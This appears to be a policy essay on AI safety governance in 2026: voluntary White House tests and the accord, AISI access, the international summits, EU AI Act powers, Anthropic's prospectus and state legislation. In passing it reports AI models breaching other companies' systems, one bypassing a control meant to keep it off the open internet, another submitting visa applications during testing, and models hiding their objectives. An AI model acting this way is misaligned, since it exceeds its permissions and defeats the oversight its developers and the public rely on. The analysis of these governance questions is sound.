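The public has learned very little about how the White House's voluntary testing framework works. On 3 August the White House said it had finalized the tests, days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their models had breached other companies' systems. Rozen (2026) noted in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* that the official gave no immediate details of the measures or of how the government would report results. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

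It makes sense to classify a test of hacking ability, since the questions could instruct an attacker, but it is harder to see why the rules for taking part should be secret. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that people should not have to accept AI's high-stakes outputs on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence". When the framework for a voluntary test is secret, outsiders have to rely heavily on that faith, because they can't tell which companies took part or how their models did.

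### Who can actually stop a release

The voluntary framework gives American officials no power to block a model, but the government has intervened anyway. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* that by July 2026 officials were choosing which companies could access new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Stan, citing Bloomberg, adds that the government had earlier blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national.

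These interventions were about who would get a powerful tool, and they don't seem to have depended on whether a company's safeguards met some standard. They do weaken the common view that government can only observe AI development, since an administration that can keep a model from foreigners evidently has ways to pressure a developer. But it had not committed to using them when a test went badly.

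Britain learned in September how little guaranteed its access to new models, when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share them with AISI until the US government had tested them. A senior official told Politico that this was "because they're American companies" and had been the policy for every new frontier model. Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI, and announced it was coordinating with the US government to widen access to the model. According to Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna had launched two days before the news broke.

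A request from another country's officials was enough to shut out AISI, which Bloomberg describes as the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world. Securing American systems first is a respectable aim, and a government should arguably get an early look at a model that can find flaws in software.

The Trump administration reversed the decision about two weeks later, according to a Telegraph report relayed by Reuters in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Developers could again give models to AISI before release. Butcher (2026) reports in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* that, around the same time, the British government was preparing to press for tougher AI security and international regulation. The episode seems a fairly good argument for putting such access into law, although a British law might not have helped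 while Washington objected.

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The summits were meant to provide some of the international agreement that AISI lacked. Governments issued a text at the end of each summit, and companies also made promises at two of them.

| Summit | Main text from governments | What it asked of frontier companies |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration, from 28 countries and the EU | Test for dangerous abilities; be open about plans to measure and limit them |
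| Seoul, May 2024 | Seoul Declaration and a ministerial statement | In a separate company pledge: publish frameworks, set thresholds, and stop if risks can't be kept below them |
| Paris, February 2025 | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable AI, from about 60 countries | Nothing new on severe risks |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | New Delhi Declaration, from nearly 90 countries and organizations | In a separate company pledge: share anonymized data on how people use AI; test models in more languages and settings |

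In the Bletchley Declaration, governments agreed that developers of the most powerful models had a particularly strong responsibility for their safety. They "encouraged" these developers to be open about safety but committed nobody to specific measures. A smaller group of governments and companies also agreed to work together on testing new models before and after release. This agreement did more than the declaration to establish AISI's role.

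The Seoul summit produced the most demanding text of the four, and the only one with a promise not to develop a model under stated conditions. The audits found that companies' follow-through was mixed. In a promise that gets less attention, ministers from more than two dozen countries also agreed in Seoul to work on identifying the thresholds at which a model's risks would become severe, and aimed to have proposals ready for Paris. The Paris statement contained no such thresholds. Companies that set their own thresholds were therefore doing work that governments had said they would help with.

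The Paris summit focused mainly on access to AI, jobs, energy use and the public interest. Its statement noted the earlier safety commitments but added nothing to them. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and the United States did not sign. Britain also declined to sign, but it objected that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and didn't do enough on national security.

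The United States did sign in New Delhi, where the declaration treated security as one of seven themes and favored voluntary measures led by industry. The companies' new promises were useful. Safeguards that work in English may fail in Hindi, so testing in more languages could expose weaknesses. But a company could keep both promises without ever delaying a model.

One explanation for the drift is that governments lost interest in severe risks as competition for investment grew. Another is that a declaration acceptable to nearly 90 countries and organizations has to address the concerns of places with no frontier developer, where affordable access to AI may matter more than the conduct of a few companies in California. Both probably contributed. The institutes' international network made a similar shift, and by the end of 2025 it had dropped "safety" from its name in favor of measurement,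 evaluation and science.

The change also removed the pressure that the Paris deadline had put on companies to publish their frameworks. Neither the Paris nor the New Delhi summit produced an official assessment of which companies had kept their commitments, so nonprofits did that work.

### The White House accord

Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia and Elon Musk for xAI, now part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon, which both signed the Seoul commitments, are not on the list. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI, and on the same day he ordered federal agencies to adopt it.

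The document has two pages, one of them for signatures. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control and audit:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how well they are aligned, during both training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and should keep models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
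2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company deals with the problems.

Large companies check their accounts in much the same way, but an auditor can compare accounts with accounting standards. The accord leaves the standards for AI to later meetings among the companies. It also has no capability thresholds. It calls on companies to find and fix problems, whereas the Seoul pledge called on them to stop, and it does not specify what happens to a model in the meantime.

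The White House accord also has no legal force. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact* (2026) found no mention of consequences for companies that fall short, and noted that companies can apparently choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, points out that even signatories' existing controls did not always work. The model behind the Hugging Face break-in had bypassed a mechanism meant to keep it off the open internet.

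Zuckerberg said afterwards that one purpose of the agreement was to assure the American public that the technology was trustworthy. Giving that assurance legitimizes the technology, but it doesn't show that the controls are ineffective, since working controls would be a good reason for trust.

Amodei and Sacks drew opposite conclusions from the accord. Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start". Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to the president's leadership. Basu took this to mean that Sacks considered the job done. The text is consistent with both views because it allows for later laws without calling for any, though Sacks's reading would leave little need for them.

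### What has happened since

On 9 October, the administration's new Super Intelligence Force, the task force in charge of AI policy, told companies that they must report security incidents involving their models. According to *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026), the immediate cause was an Anthropic model that had submitted visa applications during testing. The task force's leaders warned that they would not tolerate late notification or "a failure to take responsibility".

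*White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported that the task force adopted its charter on 15 October and commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models. The task force has 120 days, until about 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and the national cyber director run a working group on the accord, while a defense official is building a system for companies to report breaches and jailbreaks. The first meeting did not discuss new laws or rules, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), although Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* had described the White House as considering whether to give the accord legal force.

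The signatories took their main step on 3 December, when they met officials and agreed to deadlines. By 31 December each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timeline for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the pledges remain voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

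The order of these steps is a little strange, because the auditor arrives a month before the standards are due and the board committee may meet before the auditor has found anything. A company could meet every deadline before anyone has tested a control. Still, deadlines make it easier to catch a company that does nothing, and the accord had none in September.

The auditor requirement could also change what some companies do. OpenAI and Anthropic already had outside assessors working in-house and might be able to count them toward the requirement. An outside audit would probably be a bigger change for xAI, which did badly in the Future of Life Institute's index. If SpaceX hires a competent auditor by December 31 and gives it real access, the accord will have constrained at least one signatory. None of the deadlines had arrived when Stan reported them.

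At the December meeting, the officials and companies also repeated the government's view that recent AI discoveries about cryptography "do not present an immediate and widespread threat", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The assessment may be correct, but a meeting about checking the companies also became an occasion for officials to reassure the public alongside them.

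### What the European Commission can do

The European Union's AI Act imposes legal duties on providers of general-purpose models. These duties took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The heaviest duties apply to providers of models that could pose what the Act calls systemic risks. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations falls into this category, and its provider must notify the Commission.

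The Commission can demand documents. If those aren't enough, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access that may extend to source code. If an evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, the Commission can require the provider to reduce that risk. It can also restrict a model's availability in the EU, or order the provider to withdraw or recall it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the Commission can fine a provider just for refusing access to a model.

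| | AISI and CAISI | US framework of June 2026 | White House accord | European Commission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who grants access | The company | The company | The company, to an auditor it hires | The law |
| When checking starts | Often before release | Before trusted partners get the model | Auditor hired by 31 December 2026 | Mainly once a model is on the EU market |
| How long it lasts | By agreement | Up to 30 days | No end date | No fixed limit |
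| What outsiders see | Selected results | No published rules as of September 2026 | No duty to publish findings | Formal decisions, with trade secrets protected |
| Who can stop a release | The company | The company | The company | The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |

The Commission's weakness is timing, because the Act does not license models and largely exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The Commission may therefore be unable to act on a dangerous model that a company uses only internally, or on an accident during training. AISI can see a model weeks before its launch but can't act on what it finds, and the Commission, which can act, may have to wait until people are using the model. European enforcement is also very new, and the power to recall a model will do little to restrain companies until they believe the Commission would use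 it against a popular product.

Voluntary commitments have still fed into the European system. Companies can meet the Act's safety duties by following a code of practice, which calls for a framework with risk levels and safeguards, much like the ones companies had already written. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code and Meta refused. Meta must still meet the Act's duties, whereas a company that refuses to join a summit pledge has no duties under it.

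### Credibility without authority, or expertise for later

Critics argue that institutes lend credibility to companies they can't restrain, and much of the record supports this. Companies have cited tests without giving the results, no launch is known to have been delayed by one, and AISI lost access to new models at the request of a foreign government. Even the officials' expertise could make the problem worse, since an endorsement from serious scientists reassures people more than one from amateurs.

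Defenders reply that a government can't regulate what it doesn't understand. The flaws in ChatGPT Agent and in Anthropic's filters are good evidence that public employees can find problems the developers missed. AISI had tested more than 30 models by the end of 2025, experience that nobody could gain in the month after a disaster. Since 2024 it has also given away Inspect, its software for running such tests, so that other governments and researchers can use it.

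The expertise has been slower to turn into regulation. Britain's governing Labour Party promised binding rules for developers of the most powerful models in its 2024 manifesto but had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025. The American order explicitly avoids licensing. The one authority with real powers got them from the EU's AI Act, which negotiators agreed on in December 2023, a month after the Bletchley summit and before the institutes had any record of testing. So legislators did not need the institutes' findings to write a law.

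Governments may need experienced testing institutes to enforce an AI law. A European Commission official who wants to restrict a model must show a serious and substantiated concern, and the company's lawyers will attack the test behind it. Atlantic Council's *AI is sprinting past human control. Can testing and evaluation catch up?* (2026) argues that frontier AI is exposing the limits of today's testing systems. Those limits would make such a case hard even for experienced testers and hopeless for beginners. Defenders of voluntary commitments seem right about the need for experience, at least where a law exists.

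Where there is none, the value of the expertise depends on access that companies and the White House can withdraw. Skills in this field also go out of date quickly. A team that had mastered the models of early 2025 and then lost access would be of limited use by now. Its members could also earn far more at the companies they used to test.

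## What companies tell the public, recruits and investors

Anthropic used a safety arrangement to reassure customers when it mentioned AISI's tests in a launch announcement. Companies also cite their commitments to recruits, who can choose among several rich employers, and have to explain to investors what those commitments might cost. These statements are fairly good evidence of what a company uses its commitments for, especially when it tells different audiences different things, but only weak evidence of how it behaves.

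### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic filed its prospectus on 26 October 2026, before its share sale. The risk of lawsuits makes it harder for a company to leave bad news out of a prospectus than out of a blog post. It also leads lawyers to include every danger they can think of, so a warning in a prospectus does not mean the company considers the danger likely.

On the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic presents safety as a point in its favor. It explains that it is a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects and against its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly. It describes this structure as consistent with its commitment to safety. Anthropic also makes a more conventional pitch, quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic files for IPO, touting AI's ability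 to "improve how humans live"*, that the spread of AI is "one of the largest opportunities in history".

Anthropic also acknowledges that safety can conflict with its business. According to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, Anthropic's success depends largely on having the best frontier models, and the company warns that their abilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures.

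The clearest business harm in the filing comes from a dispute with the Pentagon. In February, President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to agree to all lawful uses of its models, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company now warns investors that the dispute could damage its reputation however the courts rule, and that customers may delay purchases or go elsewhere. This is good evidence that Anthropic will sometimes lose business over a principle. But this principle limits how customers may use a model, so Anthropic could hold to it and still train the next model as fast as possible.

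Advocating safety also carries political risks. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists those that Anthropic foresees, including investigations, selective enforcement, and worse treatment in government contracts and visa decisions. The company expects to keep speaking out anyway, which suggests that it doesn't talk about safety mainly to please the current government.

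The remaining warnings concern the technology itself. Anthropic writes that its safeguards "are incomplete" and that people have already got around them, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). Its models do a growing share of its research, including safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine the work meant to detect misalignment. Some models have become better at hiding their objectives, and Anthropic says its ability to measure alignment may decline as a result. It also doubts that the insurance industry as a whole could cover a catastrophic accident.

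The most important figure for a company considering a long pause may be how much it has already committed to spend. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic, in an amended filing on 2 November, put its purchase commitments and leases at about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing. At its third-quarter revenue of $17 billion, the company would take about 13 years to bring in that much. Some of the contracts require minimum payments regardless of demand. Anthropic could use the computers for safety research or for serving customers, so the contracts don't force it to train larger models. But they do make a long pause harder to afford, and suppliers can enforce them in court, whereas nobody outside the company has a comparable way to enforce its safety framework.

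### The same company to different readers

Amodei has publicly put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%. The passage on this danger in Anthropic's prospectus warns of "catastrophic or existential risks" but gives no probability. It begins "Concerns have been raised both within our organization and by other researchers". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, objects to this impersonal wording. He thinks Anthropic wanted to claim a great mission while sounding as much like a normal company as possible, and that it played down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety.

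The accounts also differ on how fast to go. In September, Amodei wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly. By Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic told investors in October that it would accept embedded evaluators but that any slowdown had to cover the whole industry. He also understands Anthropic to be saying in the prospectus that its business is built on recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops better versions of itself, and that the company would lose to its rivals without it. A month later, Amodei proposed a law with speed limits to prevent "full recursive self-improvement".

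These positions are compatible. A company that expects to lose if it alone holds back has good reason to want a rule that holds everyone back. Investors still got a different emphasis from the public. But with the six-week training delay in November, Anthropic went further alone than the prospectus had suggested it would, so at least this once its conduct was closer to what it had told the public. That complicates the assumption critics might make that investors were the ones who got the truth.

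An earlier pair of documents raised the same suspicion. In the same week in June, Anthropic took a step toward its share sale and published a paper recommending that the world keep the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* rejects the charge of hypocrisy because the company had paid "a real and continuing price" for one of its safety positions that spring. That seems a fair judgment of Anthropic's sincerity, but it doesn't show how the company would behave if keeping a position meant giving up its place at the frontier.

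No one appears to have published a systematic analysis of how AI companies' safety language varies by audience. The closest is a word count reported by Mills, in which the risk section of Anthropic's prospectus has 69,800 words, compared with 50,400 for the quantum computing company Quantinuum and 15,600 for Meta. Quantinuum is the fairer comparison because Meta's filing dates from 2012, and Anthropic's section is about 1.4 times as long as Quantinuum's. In CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, cautions that companies going public commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks.

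The length of a risk disclosure is also a poor guide to its content. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that little of the filing's risk discussion concerns the risks to everyone else, and wants a second prospectus written for the public. Anthropic's risk reports already provide some of this information, though the company can redact them.

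A useful text analysis would compare passages on the same subject, such as pausing, from launch posts, frameworks, job advertisements and filings. Coders who didn't know the intended audience would mark whether each passage contained a promise, a condition or only a hope. The analysis should also compare companies at the same stage, since a firm about to sell shares has legal reasons to emphasize risks.

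### Nine hours in September

Within nine hours on Saturday 12 September 2026, the leaders of four rival developers endorsed a slower pace of development. Days earlier, an Anthropic researcher had resigned, warning about the threat to humanity. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes the sequence of events, and *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (ABC News, 2026) covers the companies' commitments.

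| Eastern time | Who | What he said | What he committed his company to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 a.m. | Dario Amodei, Anthropic | In a 3,800-word essay, that companies need to pace the development of models | Outside evaluators with ongoing, employee-like access |
| 11 a.m. | Elon Musk, SpaceX, which owns xAI | "Dario is right" | Nothing |
| 12:30 p.m. | Sam Altman, OpenAI | "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier" | The same kind of evaluators, in a statement within days |
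| 7 p.m. | Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | That the direction was correct but the details needed work | Nothing |

None of the four promised to train any particular model more slowly. *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026) sets out Amodei's three steps. The first was to let in outside evaluators, the second was for companies in democracies to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and the third was to extend the effort to authoritarian countries. Anthropic committed only to the first, which lets outsiders watch a company's work but does not slow it. This step was not entirely new, since METR already had a team inside Anthropic in August.

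That weekend, Altman also told Fortune that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do and would do it better as a private company. Companies delay going public for many reasons, and safety is an appealing one to give. If he meant it, he believes that public shareholders make restraint harder. Anthropic, meanwhile, was preparing to go public.

Altman also said that OpenAI need not wait for a law or for an exemption from antitrust rules, which can forbid competitors to agree on limits. A company that knows joint restraint is illegal can call for it with little risk of having to follow through. By dropping that excuse, Altman made it easier to criticize OpenAI if it did nothing.

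David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, issued the same challenge to both companies late that night. If they didn't slow down voluntarily, he wrote, people would know that this was "just another bid for regulatory capture — or an election-season psyop". Regulatory capture means an industry shapes the rules meant to control it to benefit itself.

His test would mislead in both directions. A sincere company might refuse to slow down alone because it expected careless rivals to take the lead, while a cynical company seeking regulatory capture might accept a short delay to get a law that hurt its competitors more. The test still has some value, because a company that has made a real sacrifice is harder to dismiss than one that has only written an essay. By the end of November, Anthropic had delayed a training run, and OpenAI could point to the work it had slowed in August. Sacks had not challenged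 Google DeepMind to do anything, and it had kept releasing new models.

Berkowitz, writing for Axios, suggested another motive for putting safety first in public. It might be the industry's "only route to avoid a crackdown that's not on its terms". The midterm elections were then 51 days away, legislators were begging the Speaker to keep the House in session, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to force a pause and outlaw the most advanced AI.

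If that is right, the statements were partly an attempt to avert harsher rules, though not rules in general. Amodei called for regulation in the same essay, and Altman welcomed a federal framework. The promised restraint could still be real, because legislators considering a forced pause may want to see evaluators at work before they change their minds. But the motive suggests that the companies' interest in restraint could fade along with the threat of harsher rules, so their conduct in a year with less political pressure would be more informative.

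### What recruits can reveal

Amodei's claim that recruits' choices push rivals to adopt good practices rests on his own experience of hiring. He says customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, so he is well placed to notice a pattern.

But new employees have reason to tell a chief executive what he wants to hear, and people who found Anthropic's practices unconvincing work elsewhere. He also doesn't name the practices that rivals adopted or give dates, so outsiders can't check whether a rival adopted one because it was losing recruits or for another reason, such as the Seoul deadline.

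Critics within the safety movement see the same appeal as harmful. They think Anthropic's reputation attracts people who would refuse to make models more capable at OpenAI or Google DeepMind but will do so at Anthropic because they believe its leadership makes the world safer. If so, the commitments legitimize frontier work to people who might otherwise have opposed it, and speed it up by supplying talent. Both sides agree that recruits care about the commitments, but disagree about whether the safety practices those recruits help spread justify the more capable models they help build.

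Anthropic's hiring records could narrow the disagreement. In February 2026 the company removed its promise to pause. If that promise had been attracting people, the share of candidates who accepted offers should have fallen afterwards, most sharply among those who cared most about safety. The case would be stronger if no other company saw a similar drop. Anthropic has not published such figures, and its growing fame and approaching share sale would have raised the acceptance rate.

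Recruits also take a particular risk when they rely on a company's commitments. A customer who loses faith in the company can switch to another model within weeks, but an employee may have turned down other offers and spent years working there. By the time Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, employees who had joined because of it had already done much of the work they were hired to do.

### One day's share price

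The Associated Press reported that Anthropic's shares rose $14.57, or 15.9%, to close at $106.45 on 30 November, the day the company announced that it would delay training its next model. The timing suggests, but does not establish, that investors reward restraint.

Economists test such claims with an event study. They estimate how much a share price would have moved without the announcement, given what the market did, and subtract that from how much it actually moved. For example, if a share usually moves twice as much as the market, it would be expected to rise 2% on a day when the market rose 1%. If it rose 15.9% on the day of an announcement instead, the estimated effect would be 13.9 percentage points.

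Researchers normally use several months of earlier prices to estimate how much a share usually moves. Anthropic had been trading only since 19 November, so, allowing for Thanksgiving, there were six closing prices and five daily changes before the announcement. Five changes are too few to establish the share's usual movement. If they had suggested a typical daily swing of 5%, the true figure could plausibly have been anywhere from 3% to 14%. A rise of 15.9% would be extremely unusual if the typical swing were 3%, but fairly ordinary if it were 14%.

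More price data would not identify the cause. Amodei announced the delay in an essay that also proposed a federal law, and investors may have liked the law, especially if they expected it to slow Anthropic's rivals. They may have read the delay as a sign that the company felt secure in its lead. Or they may have expected the delay to save money. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, mainly because it rented $5 billion of computing power under expensive short-term contracts, and with less training it could rent less. Other news that day could also have moved the price.

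A proper study would need many announcements from several companies, with exact times so that researchers could look at prices in the minutes around each one. It would exclude days with other important news and fix the list in advance so that nobody could pick only the favorable ones. For shares that typically move 5% in a day, researchers would need about 22 usable announcements to have an 80% chance of detecting an average effect of three percentage points.

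They would also have to include occasions when companies loosened their promises. If investors value restraint for its own sake, a company's share price should fall when it announces such a change. Rivals' share prices could also help to separate the explanations, since they should rise if a delay gives competitors an advantage and fall if investors expect a law that will apply to every company. The data will be slow to arrive. Anthropic's largest retreat from its promises came nine months before its shares were listed, OpenAI has no listed shares, and AI is only one part of Google's business.

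The share price may still matter, because Anthropic's managers now know that they can announce a six-week delay without the shares collapsing, which makes the next delay easier to argue for. If the shares had fallen 15.9%, the managers would have concluded the opposite, whatever the cause of the fall.

### Benefiting from a restraint

A safety commitment can restrain a company even if it also brings the company recruits, good publicity and a higher share price. Mortgages show how a commitment can do both. A borrower who pledges her house gets a lower interest rate only because the pledge restrains her, since the bank can take the house if she stops paying.

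A hypothetical company promises a safety practice that costs $10 million a year, and the promise attracts staff worth an extra $15 million. If the staff would leave on learning that the practice had been dropped, the company keeps it and ends up safer and $5 million richer. If they would never find out, the company can drop the practice and keep the full $15 million. An outsider who looked only at recruiting would see the same benefit in both cases.

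The fact that a company benefits from a safety promise reveals little about whether the promise restrains it. The benefit becomes evidence against restraint when the company would have acted the same way without the promise, as with ordinary protection of valuable model weights, or when the company benefits before the promise requires anything. Anthropic's old promise to pause fits the second case well. It reassured recruits from 2023 onward, and the company withdrew it before it ever caused a pause. But the same policy probably did lead Anthropic to build its weapons filters, so that part of it seems to have restrained the company.

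The audience also needs some power over the company. Employees can quit and customers can leave if they learn of a breach. Ordinary shareholders have less power, because Anthropic's founders hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust chooses a majority of the board. Shareholders would struggle to force the founders to scale faster, or to make the company keep its word if they had invested because they admired its restraint.

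## Lobbying and the writing of laws

Companies also present their safety commitments to legislators. Critics expect companies to cite these commitments to argue that a bill is unnecessary, while supporters expect legislators to write the commitments into law. Both have happened since 2024, sometimes with the same bill.

### SB 1047 and the White House pledges

California's Senate Bill 1047, from 2024, covered developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required them to test a model for severe dangers before releasing it and to keep the ability to shut it down, but not to get a license. A committee of the California State Assembly thought its amendments made the bill "a strong framework for effective oversight", but warned that several details still needed work.

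OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill in a letter to its author, state senator Scott Wiener, arguing that the federal government should regulate frontier models. As evidence that federal efforts were under way, OpenAI cited the White House's voluntary commitments, which it said had "reinforced our existing practices". That wording suggests that the pledges had changed little, though it may have reassured Wiener about OpenAI's practices. OpenAI also wrote that it had "signed on to" President Biden's executive order on AI, which it described as including the commitments. This error made the pledges look more like law than they were. Only a president signs an executive order, and the companies had made their pledges three months before this one.

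OpenAI named three bills in Congress that it supported. It said they would back the US AI Safety Institute, widen access to research computing and fund AI education. None would have required a frontier developer to do anything about a dangerous model.

Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). He was nearly right. OpenAI objected to letting California's attorney general and a new state board enforce rules on weapons risks, but not to what those rules required.

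Trade groups used the pledges more directly. In the California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024), a coalition urged Assembly members to vote "no" and said that many of its members had signed the White House commitments because they supported a national approach. After the bill passed, CCIA (2024), a technology association whose members include Google and Meta, joined other groups in asking Governor Gavin Newsom to veto it. They cited the commitments again and offered to support an executive order or another bill the following year.

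Google and Meta also sent letters. Meta wrote that the bill threatened to make California unfavorable to AI development, according to a Reuters report carried by ThePrint. LAist noted that Google, Meta and Microsoft wrote little about the bill's whistleblower protections in their long letters. Those protections would have made it safer for employees to reveal that a company was ignoring its own promises.

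The bill's supporters drew the opposite conclusion from the same pledges. They argued that the largest developers had already promised to test their models, so a law would only make them keep their word. The pledges therefore gave supporters a reason to call the law easy to obey and opponents a reason to call it unnecessary.

Anthropic took a position between the two sides. In July 2024, it told the legislature that it would support the bill only if Wiener amended it. It objected to broad powers to punish companies before any harm had occurred and cited company frameworks and the Seoul commitments. In August, Wiener dropped a planned state agency for frontier models and largely limited the attorney general's claims for penalties to cases of actual harm or imminent danger. Anthropic (2024) then told Newsom that the bill was "halfway between our suggested version and the original" and that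 its benefits probably outweighed its costs.

Amodei gave his own account of this in a long post on 7 December 2026, translated in 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026). He had concluded that all the large AI companies detested the bill, and that it would almost certainly fail unless at least one of them was willing to be neutral. He drafted several alternative versions, wrote most of the letter proposing amendments, and tried to persuade the rest of the industry to soften its opposition. He thinks he almost succeeded. He also blames safety advocates for pushing too strong a bill, which in his view unintentionally helped create the coalition that fought regulation over the next two years. This claim is hard to test because the investors in that coalition had their own reasons to organize.

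Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that it selected models by their cost and computing power, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings. He also rejected OpenAI's main argument, that California should wait for Washington to act. The pledges were clearly part of the campaign against the bill, but Newsom's stated reasons do not show that they persuaded him. Members of Congress from California had also lobbied against the bill, and their warnings about the state's economy may have mattered more.

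### What California and New York kept

Wiener's next attempt, Senate Bill 53, fits the supporters' prediction well. Newsom signed it in September 2025. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, report serious incidents to the state, and protect whistleblowers. An earlier version would have required annual independent audits from 2030, but legislators dropped that requirement before the final vote.

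Anthropic endorsed the bill that September. It said the law would formalize what it and other developers already did, and that without such a law, companies might be tempted to cut back their safety programs to compete. According to Amodei, Anthropic had earlier written a stronger draft that contributed to the bill, and the bill's author then made concessions so that at least one other large company would be neutral.

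OpenAI asked Newsom in August 2025 to count a developer as complying with California's rules if it had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. This request is better evidence for the critics than OpenAI's 2024 letter on SB 1047, which mentioned voluntary commitments as one sign of progress among several. In 2025, OpenAI wanted a voluntary testing agreement, which a company can leave, to replace a statutory duty. The final law makes a much narrower concession, letting the state accept compliance with a federal standard about as strict as its own, but only for incident reports.

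The Consumer Technology Association and Chamber of Progress, two trade groups that Google supports, lobbied against SB 53. Meta called it a positive step after Newsom signed it.

New York's legislature passed a stronger bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have forbidden a developer to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which came close to turning the Seoul promise into law. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark criticized parts of it as too broad. The AI Alliance, an industry group that includes Meta, told legislators that it was unworkable. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December only after legislative leaders agreed to rewrite it along the lines of SB 53. The rewrite removed the ban on releasing dangerous models and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the result.

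California and New York each modeled a law on the voluntary framework. California dropped the audits and New York dropped the ban, both provisions that most companies had not volunteered for. This matches Karnofsky's complaint that legislators copied the form of the commitments more than their demanding parts.

Amodei sees SB 53 as a first step. He says its passage let Anthropic press for stronger bills in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts, and he credits the company with a key role in Illinois, which he says now has the strongest law in the country. But in Utah, a frontier AI bill died in the state senate in 2026 after the Trump administration sent a letter calling it "unfixable" (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). Its Republican sponsor, Doug Fiefia, then unseated a sitting senator. The administration dislikes AI regulation, so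 it did not need a company's pledge as a reason to oppose the bill.

### Europe's code of practice

The clearest proposal to use voluntary rules instead of a law came from governments. In November 2023, as negotiators were finishing the EU's AI Act, France, Germany and Italy proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" for the models underlying products like ChatGPT. Their proposal failed, and the Act's code of practice became a way to meet legal duties rather than a replacement for them.

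Independent experts wrote the code with comments from about a thousand participants. The campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained that model developers got separate workshops with the experts in charge. Some changes between drafts moved the code closer to the companies' frameworks. An early draft required every company to assess the risk of large-scale discrimination, but the final version, from July 2025, names four risks that all must assess: weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Google DeepMind's framework covers largely the same risks.

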